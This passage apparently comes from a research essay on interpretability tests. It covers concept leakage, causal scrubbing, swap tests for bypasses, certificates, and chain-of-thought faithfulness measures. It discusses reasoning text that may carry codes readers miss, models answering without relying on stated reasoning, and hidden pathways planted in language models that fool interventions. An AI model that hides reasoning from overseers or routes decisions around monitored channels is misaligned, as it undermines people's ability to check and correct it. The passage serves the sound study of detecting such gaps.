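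Rounding is a crude replacement. For label-free models, Skirzyński and colleagues set the score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values, so a score just above the threshold could move a long way. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the extreme value rather than the loss of a hidden code. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* raises the deeper problem that if a unit carries other information, the concept alone does not determine what the unit's value should be. Taking the score from another input with the same reading at least gives a value that the network produces.

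Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, applies this idea to a whole network. The experimenter states a hypothesis about what each part of the network represents. Working backwards from the output, a program replaces each part's value with the value that part takes on a random input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. It then measures how well the network still performs. For the bird classifier, the grey-wing score could come from one photograph of a grey wing and the beak score from another photograph with a matching beak. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get values from arbitrary inputs, so the method also tests for a bypass.

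In the two-score example, scrubbing would break the link between the scores and reduce the classifier to guessing. But the result is usually averaged over many replacements, which can hide changes that cancel out. A very detailed hypothesis also passes the test easily, for the same reason that a reading with every decimal place does.

An experimenter can make a same-reading replacement in text by paraphrasing a written chain of reasoning, which changes the wording but keeps the meaning. The answer should then stay the same. If it depends on the choice between "so" and "therefore", the text carries a code that its readers miss. But no fixed threshold defines the reading of a paragraph, so a paraphrase may drop a detail that matters, in which case a changed answer is not evidence of a code. A code in the order of the steps could also survive any paraphrase that keeps the order.

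### The case for keeping some leakage

Methods that remove leakage tend to reduce accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that when the list of concepts is incomplete, removing leakage is not worth the lost accuracy, and it is better to control the extra information.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* when it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation has a part $\bar{C}_i$ that changes when a user corrects the concept, and a remainder $R_i$. Sufficiency requires the remainders together to hold whatever the input says about the label beyond the concepts:

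$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

Localisation requires the information a concept adds about the label to be in the part the user can change. To encourage this, training includes an extra penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, for predicting the wrong label after every named concept has been set to its true value.

The main experiment uses bird photographs and only 22 concepts. A model trained with this penalty also had 500 unnamed units, which gave it plenty of room for other information. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model trained to predict from the concepts alone, and the two models predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting concepts also improved its accuracy, whereas the same design without the penalty had responded poorly to corrections.

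Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how the two models weighted their inputs. For each species, the five largest weights in the leaky model included on average 4.31 of the five largest in the concept-only model. This is close to the 4.45 shared by two concept-only models from different random starts. Without the penalty, the leaky model's overlap with the concept-only model was 2.01.

This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts sensibly, but it doesn't show that they account for its outputs. Hundreds of small weights can still decide close cases when five weights are large, and the extra 26 points of accuracy must have come from something other than the 22 concepts. A same-reading replacement on the 500 unnamed units would show how many predictions depend on those units.

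Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that incomplete concepts prevent even a model without leakage from fully explaining its predictions. This seems to mix up explaining the model's output with explaining how the classes differ. If a model confuses two bird species because its only inputs are 22 concepts, those concepts don't explain what distinguishes the species, but they fully account for the model's mistake. The defence is more convincing in its claim that a partial explanation can be useful. A radiologist may reasonably prefer an accurate model that responds to corrections and shows some of the reasons for its predictions. The developer should then describe the concepts as only some of the reasons.

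### When a correct correction makes things worse

A leaky model's response to corrections matters a great deal to this defence, and the evidence on it has since become less favourable. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, a paper that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, study what happens when a user corrects some concepts and leaves the rest. If $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the expected loss on the task after the user sets the concepts in $S$ to their true values, the harm is

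$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing.$$

A positive value means that true information made the predictions worse.

A theorem shows that the two conditions for benign leakage, localisation and sufficiency, do not limit the harm that correcting a concept can cause. For any level of harm, there is an example in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, and correcting the concept causes more harm than that. These examples can combine rare concept errors with very large losses, so the theorem does not show that large harm is common.

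The harm arises because the label predictor has learned to work with the concept predictor's mistakes. Suppose the concept predictor often mistakes white wings in shadow for grey. An unnamed unit registers the shadow, and the label predictor learns that "grey" with "shadow" means a white-winged species. When the user corrects "grey" to "white", the shadow unit keeps its value. The label predictor now receives a combination that was rare or absent in training, and may give a worse answer than before.

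To discourage this, Verghese and colleagues add a second penalty. With $\ell_S$ as the loss on one example after corrections to the concepts in $S$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\right)\right].$$

It is positive whenever correcting one more concept, $i$, increases the loss. The training procedure samples which concepts have already been corrected, from none to all but one.

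They tested the penalties on bird photographs, using 80 sets of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction for each model. Without the penalties, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 on average. After training with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, it lowered the loss by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the loss still rose above its starting value at some point. Adding $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}}$ reduced this to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

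The 91.2% figure makes the problem look worse than it is because it counts any increase, however small. The average worst increase was 0.0054 with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ alone and 0.0004 with both penalties. Leakage is probably not the only cause. Verghese and colleagues note that correcting one concept while leaving a related one wrong can create an unfamiliar combination, even when the concept list is complete. But harm increased as the concepts left more of the task unexplained, which is also when relying on other information would help a model most.

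The second penalty is an improvement for someone who corrects three concepts out of 50. It adjusts the unnamed units and the label predictor so that corrections help, but it does not remove the information in those units. A model can therefore respond well to every correction while much of what determines its output remains outside the reading.

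## Whether a clean channel test rules out a bypass

A network has no bypass in any reachable state if it passes every whole-message swap, over all pairs of inputs and with the full outputs compared. Nobody can run that test on a realistic system, because a thousand photographs give 999,000 ordered pairs, and a classifier in use will receive photographs outside that thousand. Stricter scoring and more pairs close most of the gaps in practical tests. But some networks pass every possible message swap even though their ordinary answers come from somewhere other than the message.

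Suppose a toy network has to output a number from 0 to 9. The message $m$ holds the number, and $r$ is the same number computed again outside the channel. The two agree on every ordinary input. If the base input is a 2 and the source input is an 8, a network without a bypass outputs 8 when the source message replaces the base message.

### Gaps that a stricter test closes

The most lenient criterion counts a swap as a success whenever the output changes. Suppose the toy network outputs $r$ when $m$ and $r$ agree, and "unsure" when they differ. Every swap between two different numbers then changes the output, so the score is 100%, even though every number the network outputs is a copy of $r$. If a swap counts as a success only when the output matches the source's output, the same swaps score zero.

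Swapping one part of the message at a time can hide a bypass, even if every part is tested. For example, a bird classifier might receive wing colour and beak shape through the message and also have direct access to both. It follows the message unless both attributes conflict with the direct input, in which case it follows the direct input. Each single swap creates at most one conflict, so the output always follows the message. Replacing both of a gull's attributes with a crow's creates two conflicts, and the output stays at "gull". With 112 attributes there are 6,216 pairs to test, and another network might switch only after three conflicts, so it is easier to swap the whole message.

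A bypass too weak to change the top label on the tested photographs may still determine it on others. Suppose a classifier outputs "gull" if a total score is positive and "crow" if it is negative. On sharp photographs, the message contributes 5 points in either direction and a bypass contributes 2. After a swap between a gull and a crow, the two contributions have opposite signs, but the message's is larger by 3, so the top label always matches the message. On a blurry photograph, the message might contribute only 1 point, and then the bypass determines the label. Comparing the scores on the sharp photographs would have shown totals of 3 after the swap, instead of the 7 in the source runs.

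The choice of score has affected results. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) compared a digit classifier with a reduced version of it under swaps of hidden units. When each unit was swapped with a probability of 0.2 or less, a score based on top labels and one based on the full probabilities gave similar results, between 0.94 and 0.99. At a probability of 0.5, the top-label score was 0.674 and the probability-based score was 0.578, a difference too large to attribute to sampling error.

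### How many pairs are enough

A bypass that acts only on rare inputs can survive a large test by luck. If a random pair of inputs fails with probability $\rho$, then $n$ independent pairs all pass with probability $(1-\rho)^n$, which is about $e^{-\rho n}$. To keep the chance of missing the bypass down to $\beta$, a researcher therefore needs about

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\rho}$$

pairs. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, give this formula for the number of random checks it takes to catch a wrong causal model. The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, so with $\beta = 0.05$ the formula also works in reverse: if $n$ random pairs all pass, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

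Ten thousand clean pairs put an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. A sample that size has only a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million failure, and a 95% chance would take three million pairs. Such a rare failure hardly matters in a bird classifier, but it could matter a lot in a system that handles millions of requests a day or one in which somebody has planted a trigger.

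Reusing photographs weakens the bound because the pairs are no longer independent. Pairing 100 photographs with each other gives 9,900 ordered pairs but only 100 different base photographs. If the bypass acts on one base photograph in a thousand, this test has less than a 10% chance of including one of them. A test with 9,900 pairs of new photographs would almost certainly include one.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the pairs were drawn from, so a test on daytime photographs can't rule out a bypass at dusk. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) recommends searching for the worst inputs as well as averaging. It takes three published circuits, which are parts of a language model that supposedly carry out a task, and looks for the inputs on which each circuit's output differs most from the full model's. A circuit that fails on sentences about romantic objects, for instance,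 can still have a high average score if few test sentences mention one. Only the circuit for a greater-than comparison had no significant failures of this kind. A search like this may find a rare bypass much sooner than random sampling would. If it finds nothing, though, the $3/n$ bound doesn't apply, because the inputs were not drawn at random.

### When the direct computation agrees with the message

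More pairs do not help with the following version of the toy network, which adds the outputs of two branches. The direct branch gives $r$ if $r$ equals $m$, and zero otherwise. The message branch gives $m$ if the two differ, and zero otherwise. On ordinary inputs $r$ and $m$ are always equal, so the direct branch gives the answer and the message branch gives zero.

When a researcher swaps in a different message, the network uses the message branch and the output matches the source's, so every message swap passes. Replacing $r$ while keeping the message also reveals nothing, because the network uses the message branch whenever $r$ and the message disagree. In the notation used so far, $f(m, r) = m$ for every combination, so by definition this network has no bypass.

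This network works for someone who wants to predict the output from the message, or to change the output by editing the message. The message also determines which branch is active. But an explanation is supposed to state what determined the output, and on ordinary inputs an engineer could delete the message branch without changing any answer, so it would be wrong to claim that the answer was computed from the message.

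Philosophers call a related pattern preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes it as two routes that could each have produced an outcome, one of which operates and prevents the other from operating. Changing either cause alone therefore doesn't change the outcome. In an example used in *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw made no difference according to a simple counterfactual test.

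Their remedy is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, so that without Suzy's throw the bottle survives. The same method works on the toy network. If the researcher changes $r$ while holding the message branch at zero, its value in the ordinary run, the output drops from 2 to 0. This shows that the direct computation was supplying the answer. The experiment requires access to the parts of the network after the channel.

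Trained networks do contain backups of this kind. GPT-2 small has primary attention heads that copy the right name into a sentence, and backup heads that take over when researchers disable the primary ones. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed each group alone, the backups seemed to matter more, with an effect on the model's preference for the right name of 0.74, against 0.14 for the primary heads. When they also held many different sets of other components fixed and averaged the results, the primary heads had the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that standard interventions on networks systematically miss causes that have a backup. These results concern components inside a model, so they do not show that any trained channel works like the toy network, but they make that possibility harder to dismiss.

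A network is also unlikely to check for exact agreement. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 99, and the direct branch determines the output whenever $m$ and $r$ differ by no more than 1. This is a real bypass, but only 198 of the 9,900 ordered pairs of different numbers reveal it. A researcher would record a score of 98% and might well attribute the other 2% to noise. But if a user corrected the message from 41 to 42, the output would stay at 41. Since users mostly make small corrections, a good test should include pairs with nearly identical messages as well as random ones.

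### Swaps that create unfamiliar states

A failed swap can also mislead, since the swap may create a combination of values that no real input produces. Suppose a third toy network outputs the message $m$, plus 50 whenever $m$ and $r$ differ. On ordinary inputs they match, so the output is just the message. Swapping an 8 into a run on 2 gives 58 instead of 8. This counts as a bypass, even though the network's ordinary answers come entirely from the message.

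The table compares three versions of the toy network, with a base of 2 and a source of 8. In the last column, the researcher repeats the swap while keeping the later parts of the network within the ranges they cover on ordinary inputs:

| Network | Ordinary output | Output after the swap | Output with later parts kept in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages $m$ and $r$ | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Uses $r$ if the two agree, otherwise $m$ | 2 | 8 | 0 |
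| Uses $m$, and adds 50 if the two differ | 2 | 58 | 8 |

The swap test passes only the network that ordinarily answers from $r$ and fails the one that ordinarily answers from $m$. A message swap shows what happens when the message and the rest of the network disagree, but they agree in ordinary use. The last column distinguishes all three cases. In the averaging network, every part stays within its usual range, so the restriction changes nothing and the failure indicates a real bypass.

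*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily interventions produce states that a network would not normally produce. Suppose a network's ordinary states for one class fill a disc of radius $R$ around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(R, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, R)$ gives $(R, R)$, which lies outside the disc, at a distance of $R\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides follow the axes. Swapping a single concept score can therefore create a message that the network would never produce, but swapping the whole message avoids this.

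Unfamiliar states can produce false successes as well as false failures. In a worked example by Grant and colleagues, a small network adds up three units and outputs class A if the sum is positive. The third unit is zero on all four ordinary states. The researcher adds the average difference between the two classes to a class-B state. The sum rises from 0 to 0.5, as it should if the network uses this difference to recognise class A, but the entire 0.5 comes from the third unit. Grant and colleagues describe the result as if it held for both class-B states, but the other one changes class through a unit that ordinary class-A inputs also use.

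The damage may not show until later. In an extended version of the example, the altered state gives class A as expected until a context signal rises above 0.75, and then it gives a third class, C. A signal of 0.8 would not change the answer for any ordinary state. A swap that succeeds in one context can therefore fail in another, and testing every context is not feasible.

To test whether researchers can detect such cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The models chose between "is" and "are" in one task and between "he" and "she" in the other. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models answered as before. After an intervention, Liu and Chen could switch a pathway off to see whether the result had depended on it.

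Measuring how far an altered state is from the nearest ordinary one did not catch false successes. On the pronoun task, the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to ordinary states than the genuine successes were. The distance measures had an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test like the one in the last column of the table. They reran the model with each later neuron restricted to its range in ordinary runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, this test identified false successes with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00. When the pathways used unusual combinations of ordinary values, the AUC on the three larger models was only 0.39 to 0.70.

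In unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. It flagged none of those that copied an entire activation from another run, which most closely resemble a whole-message swap. This is reassuring for swap tests, but only about the kind of pathway the test can detect. In the planted models, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the pathways that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of the others.

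False successes were far more common when a program searched for the best place to intervene. When out-of-range pathways were present, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes on the pronoun task depended on those pathways. No such search takes place when the channel is chosen in advance.

### A planted bypass that a certificate missed

Khanzadeh and colleagues built a bypass into three image classifiers and ran a certification method on them. Each image shows three handwritten digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. Digits of 5 or more count as large. A small pointer selects the left digit, and a large one selects the right. The label is 1 if the selected digit is large. For example, if the pointer is a 7 and the right digit is a 9, the label is 1.

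Each digit also has a hue between green and red. In the images available to the auditor, large digits are always close to red and small ones close to green. So the auditor cannot tell from observation alone whether a network relies on a digit's shape or its hue.

Each digit has its own encoder, a small network that ends in a single unit. In the ordinary classifiers, a router uses the pointer's unit to decide whether to pass on the left or the right digit's unit. In the bypass classifiers, the router instead uses a second encoder of the pointer. The pointer's unit and the second encoder both respond to the pointer's hue and agree on every observed image, but the pointer's unit does not affect the output.

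The method, Interventional Separation Selection, starts with all the candidate high-level models that fit the observations. It then repeats three steps:

1. Find the cheapest intervention on which two remaining candidates predict outputs more than 0.05 apart.
2. Run the intervention on the network.
3. Discard the candidates that predicted the wrong output.

The method stops when no intervention within a size limit, called the radius, separates the remaining candidates. If the true model was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate is then within 0.05 of the network's output on every intervention within the radius. A hue change counts as the size of the change, and replacing a digit with one of the other size counts as 1. In "white-box" runs, the auditor can also set the pointer's unit, which counts as half the size of the change.

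For the ordinary networks, the guarantee held in all 1,728 runs where the true model was among the candidates. For the bypass networks, the certificates were also correct when the auditor could only edit images, because a model whose router uses the pointer's hue predicts those edits perfectly. But their white-box certificates were often void, meaning that at least one remaining candidate was wrong about an intervention the certificate covered. This happened in 97% of runs at radius 1 and 37% at radius 0.5.

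The certificates failed because the router used the pointer's unit in every candidate, and the method looks only for interventions where the candidates' predictions differ. In a simpler experiment with yes-or-no units, the error also spread to the left digit. In one run, the method flipped the pointer's unit to learn about that digit. The unit had no effect, so the output stayed the same and the method discarded the correct description of the left digit.

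Khanzadeh and colleagues then tested each void certificate with up to twenty random interventions from within the radius and refuted 69% of the certificates. Choosing interventions at random from the start, whether or not the candidates disagreed, eliminated every candidate in 97% of runs. If each random intervention had the same chance of exposing the error, refuting 69% of certificates within twenty attempts would imply a chance of about 6% per intervention. The formula above would then give about 50 interventions for a 95% chance of catching the error. This figure is rough because some void certificates were surely harder to refute than others.

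Whole-message swaps, which replace all three units with those from another image, would have exposed this bypass much faster. The output is wrong whenever the two pointers select different sides and the source's left and right digits differ in size. This happens in about a quarter of random pairs, so the probability that twenty swaps all miss the bypass is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. The random interventions in the experiment did worse because many of them, such as slight changes of hue, did not involve the pointer's unit.

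### What a statistical certificate guarantees

Asiaee proposes a certificate that does not require the right model to be among the candidates. The researcher chooses a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, such as whether the network and the high-level model give the same label. The certificate is a confidence interval for the average score over those distributions.

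Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. Someone who checks the score after every hundred swaps and stops at the first good result has many chances to be fooled. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ such that

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for all } n \geq 1) \geq 1 - \delta,$$

where $\theta$ is the true average and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. The guarantee covers every interval in the series at once, so the researcher can check as often as they like and stop at any point.

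The method also lets researchers concentrate on suspected failures and still report a valid average. If $\Pi$ is the chosen distribution of interventions and $\tilde{q}$ is one that favours likely failures, the program samples from the mixture

$$q = (1 - \alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde{q}$$

and multiplies each score by $\Pi / q$. Interventions that the program samples too often thus get less weight, and the estimate still refers to $\Pi$. In Asiaee's experiments this helped more with finding failures than with certifying good explanations. Certifying a fidelity of at least 0.90 for one reduced digit classifier took 131 tests with a mixture and 64 without.

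A bypass is still possible when average fidelity is high, since a fidelity of 0.99 allows one swap in a hundred to fail. The bound on the failure rate also depends on the type of interval. After 10,000 clean swaps, Hoeffding's inequality only limits the failure rate to about 1.2%, forty times the $3/n$ bound. The intervals Asiaee prefers are narrower when the scores vary little, and they reduced the number of tests in the experiments by a factor of 10 to 30.

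The result also depends heavily on which interventions the researcher chooses. The reduced classifier in the 64-test example agreed with the original in an estimated 99.0% of tests when the program gave each unit a 0.1 probability of being swapped. The same two networks agreed in only an estimated 68.9% of tests when that probability was 0.5, and both estimates are accurate.

Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates an average and cannot show whether the high-level model captures the network's causal structure. For the toy network that answers from $r$ whenever $r$ agrees with the message, message swaps would yield a correct certificate of near-perfect fidelity under any distribution.

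## Tests on the reasoning steps of language models

A language model that writes out its reasoning normally still has the prompt in context when it answers, so it can answer from the prompt and bypass the written reasoning. A test that required a perfect score would therefore fail nearly every model. A more useful test measures how often the answer follows the written reasoning, and on which tasks.

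Lanham and colleagues introduced the basic tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. A change shows that the text affects the answer, but the edit may only have confused the model. To rule this out, a researcher has to know what answer the edited reasoning should lead to, and ordinary prose is rarely precise enough to determine that.

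### Edits with a known result

The fixed-rule tasks of Somov and colleagues avoid this. Besides handing the last step to a program, they tested how well 12 models carry it out themselves. Suppose a function in CRUXEval, the code task, adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the model writes $y = 4$ in its trace and answers 8. The experimenters change $y = 4$ to $y = 7$ in the trace and have the model write only the final answer, with the code still in the prompt. The answer should now be 14 if the model works from the trace, or 8 again if it works from the code.

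This is a counterfactual edit, which makes a correct structure wrong. When the model's structure is already wrong, the experimenters correct it instead. They report $F_{\text{ID}}$, which counts answers that agree with the model's own structure, and $F_{\text{OOD}}$ (out-of-distribution), the share of answers after the edit that agree with the edited structure. They also report $F_{\text{Strong}}$, which requires agreement both before and after the edit.

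A model's answer can match its edited reasoning even if it didn't match the original reasoning. In one of the paper's chemistry examples, the model marks four checklist items true but gives a grade of 6 instead of 4. After the experimenters correct the checklist to two true items, the model gives a grade of 2. This case counts towards $F_{\text{OOD}}$ but not towards the other two scores.

The table gives averages over the 12 models. The last column is $F_{\text{Strong}}$ divided by $F_{\text{ID}}$, which is the share of initially consistent cases in which the model also followed the edit:

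| Task | $F_{\text{ID}}$ | $F_{\text{OOD}}$ | $F_{\text{Strong}}$ | Consistent cases that followed the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers (RiceChem) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 72% |
| Fact-checking claims (AVeriTeC) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 65% |
| Checking statements against a table (TabFact) | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 75% |
| Predicting the output of code (CRUXEval) | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 49% |

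Somov and colleagues report an average gap between $F_{\text{ID}}$ and $F_{\text{Strong}}$ of about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. The average across all 12 models is 18 points on RiceChem and 24 on both AVeriTeC and CRUXEval. Without the largest model, the averages are 18, 23 and 20, which may explain the published range. The gap on TabFact is only 7 points, but the models were rarely consistent on that task to begin with.

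### Models that can do without their reasoning

Qwen3-235B, the largest model, had the largest gap between $F_{\text{ID}}$ and $F_{\text{Strong}}$. On CRUXEval, its $F_{\text{ID}}$ was 0.74, the highest of the 12, but its $F_{\text{Strong}}$ was only 0.16. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, had an $F_{\text{ID}}$ of 0.26 and an $F_{\text{Strong}}$ of 0.13. The large model's traces agreed with its answers far more often, but editing them had only slightly more effect. Its $F_{\text{Strong}}$ on chemistry grading was 0.70, so the low score on CRUXEval was not because it was bad at applying rules.

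Somov and colleagues explain the code-trace results by proposing that the model can work out the answer directly, and they extend this explanation to the other tasks. In chemistry grading, knowing chemistry doesn't tell the model how many items on a particular checklist are true, so it needs the checklist. Accuracy without any intermediate structure fits this explanation, averaging 0.82 on AVeriTeC and 0.27 on RiceChem.

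The explanation is plausible, but there are only four tasks, and they differ in other ways. CRUXEval, where the effect is largest, also has no measurement of accuracy without a trace. Qwen3-235B's drop from 0.45 to 0.10 on AVeriTeC is probably not evidence for or against the explanation. When the experimenters told this model to give priority to the checklist, its accuracy fell to 0.04, and stronger wording reduced it to zero. Guessing between two verdicts would give an accuracy of about 0.5, so the model was most likely producing output that the scoring program could not read.

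A model that answers 8 after the edit to $y = 7$ is right about what the code returns, so it might have recognised the 7 as a mistake and corrected for it. Somov and colleagues tested this by telling models that somebody might have altered the structure and that the structure should take priority over everything else. The strongest wording raised the $F_{\text{Strong}}$ of Qwen-3 32B on AVeriTeC from 0.50 to 0.76, but that of Qwen3-235B on CRUXEval stayed at around 0.15. Models also seem to be poor at noticing such edits. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) report that reasoning models detected changes with only very modest accuracy and struggled to identify what had changed.

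Even so, as with the toy networks, an edit shows only what happens when the trace and the code disagree. The score of 0.16 therefore means that a user cannot control this model's answers by editing its traces, but not that the original answer of 8 came from the code.

In most cases, models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. Somov and colleagues conclude that edits disrupt a right answer more reliably than they repair a wrong one. But corrections fall on harder problems, because they apply only where the model got the structure wrong, while counterfactual edits apply only where it got the structure right. Following a correction is also weaker evidence that the model used the structure, because a correct structure leads to the correct answer, which the model may have found in some other way.

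Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar link with difficulty in free-form reasoning. They put an error into one step of a correct chain of thought, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the final answer was wrong in 3.9% of runs on school arithmetic, 22.3% on MMLU exam questions and 40.9% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on these was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. The errors were numerical in the arithmetic problems and verbal in the other two sets, but this does not seem to explain the difference. When they put numerical errors into BBH's multi-step arithmetic, 64.5% of the answers were wrong.

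In this experiment, the model could write further steps after the planted error and correct it there, so a right answer does not show that the model bypassed its reasoning. It is unclear how often the model made such corrections. When Jia and Mu had another language model sort the recoveries into silent and explicit ones, the silent share ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the judge's instructions. The share of wrong answers does not have this problem, although some wrong answers may have had nothing to do with the planted error. Human annotators decided that the model had ignored the error in 40% of one group of BBH cases that a simple rule had labelled as following it.

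### Replacing hidden states instead of words

Instead of editing the reasoning text, a researcher can change the hidden states at the reasoning positions. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, do this one layer at a time. They run a model with and without written reasoning. At layer $\ell$ of the run with reasoning, they replace the hidden states at the reasoning positions with states from the other run. The resulting drop in the log-probability of a reference answer is $d_{\text{cot}}$, which is set to zero if the log-probability rises.

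Replacing any large set of hidden states may do some damage, so they need a control. They make the same replacement at an equal number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning and average the drop over several random choices, which gives $d_{\text{ctrl}}$. The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) is then

$$\text{CMI}_\ell = \frac{\max(0,\; d_{\text{cot}} - d_{\text{ctrl}})}{\max(d_{\text{cot}} + d_{\text{ctrl}},\; \tau)},$$

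where $\tau$ is a small constant that keeps the ratio stable. If both drops are tiny, the index is set to zero. Suppose the answer's log-probability falls by 0.6 when the experimenters replace the reasoning states and by 0.2 when they replace the control states. The index is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Drops of 3 and 1 also give 0.5, so the index reflects how specific the effect is to the reasoning positions and not how large it is.

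Sathyanarayanan and colleagues define bypass as $1 - \text{CMI}_\ell$, but explain that a low $\text{CMI}_\ell$ does not necessarily mean the model bypassed its reasoning. If the model copies the information it needs from its reasoning to the answer position in the early layers, replacing the reasoning states in a later layer will have no effect, even though the reasoning determined the answer. A low value shows only that the answer no longer depends on the reasoning positions at that layer.

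They report the index averaged over all layers, which makes it hard to interpret. A model that uses its reasoning in only 3 of 32 layers cannot average more than 0.094, even if it depends completely on the reasoning in those layers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, the averages for 11 models ranged from 0.0000 to 0.1230. Phi-4-mini-reasoning averaged 0.0820, while phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but has no special training for reasoning, averaged 0.0065. This might mean that training for reasoning matters more than size, but the per-model figures need checking. The published rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, including the number of layers, so at least one is probably a copying error.

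In another experiment, the answers of Qwen3-4B, the model with an average of 0.0000, followed its stated steps about three quarters of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave it lists of made-up facts in the form "The r of X is Y", with invented words for the names. To answer a question, the model had to follow a chain of two to six facts and state each intermediate name. For every step, the experimenters also changed one fact in the prompt so that the step would lead to a different name and the chain to a different final answer.

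They recorded the hidden states at the tokens where the model stated the new name, put them into the original run at the matching tokens, and let the model continue. The swap succeeds only if the model gives the answer that follows from the new name.

| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Answers that changed to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Swapping the hidden states of the stated step (layer 8) | 76.9% |
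| Putting the same states at a random position | 11.3% |
| Swapping the hidden states of the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Swapping after the model has given its answer | 0% |
| Editing the stated name in the text | 88.2% |

The effect disappeared by layer 20 of 36. This is expected given the caveat about the CMI, since by then the model has presumably read the name and passed it on. The difference in tasks must also matter, because a model can answer a StrategyQA question from general knowledge but can learn an invented fact only by reading it.

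On the items that received both treatments, text editing changed the answer as predicted 11.4 percentage points more often than the hidden-state swap did. The difference was 20.2 points for chains of two facts and 6.6 for chains of six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness and that its scores should be treated as upper bounds.

That depends on what the channel is. If it is the text that people read, editing the text replaces the whole message at that step. A swap at layer 8 leaves in place the original word and the states it produced in lower layers, and later tokens can still use them. Some of the 11 points could therefore come from an incomplete swap rather than a flaw in text editing. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge the related point that an edit to the text is visible in the context, while a swap of hidden states is not.

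A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, did worse with longer chains. Its rate of reaching the target answer fell from 68.4% for two facts to 29.7% for six, while Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. This seems to conflict with Jia and Mu's finding of more dependence on harder tasks, but they counted any wrong answer, which a struggling model often gives. To reach a particular target after six steps, a model must do everything else correctly.

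### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

All of these tests need a task built for the purpose or a matched control. Jia and colleagues wanted measures that would work on any task, without an edit or a known target. They ask for three properties. With $x$ for the prompt, $m$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the answer, these are:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning determines the answer, so the uncertainty $H(a \mid m)$ is low.
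- Completeness: given the reasoning, the prompt says nothing further about the answer, so $I(x; a \mid m) \approx 0$.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A model's reasoning can be sufficient, necessary or complete without being all three. If the model guesses an answer and then writes a good argument for it, the reasoning is sufficient but not necessary. If a hint in the prompt changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning is incomplete.

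To measure sufficiency, they give the reasoning to a separate reference model and compute the entropy of its predicted answer. Using another model avoids the risk that the original one finds meaning in its text that nobody else would. For the other two properties they have two kinds of measure. One kind compares the model's answer distribution $p(a \mid x, m)$ with what it predicts when a mask blocks attention from the answer to part of the context:

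$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(a \mid x, m)\,\|\,p(a \mid m)\big), \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(a \mid x, m)\,\|\,p(a \mid x)\big).$$

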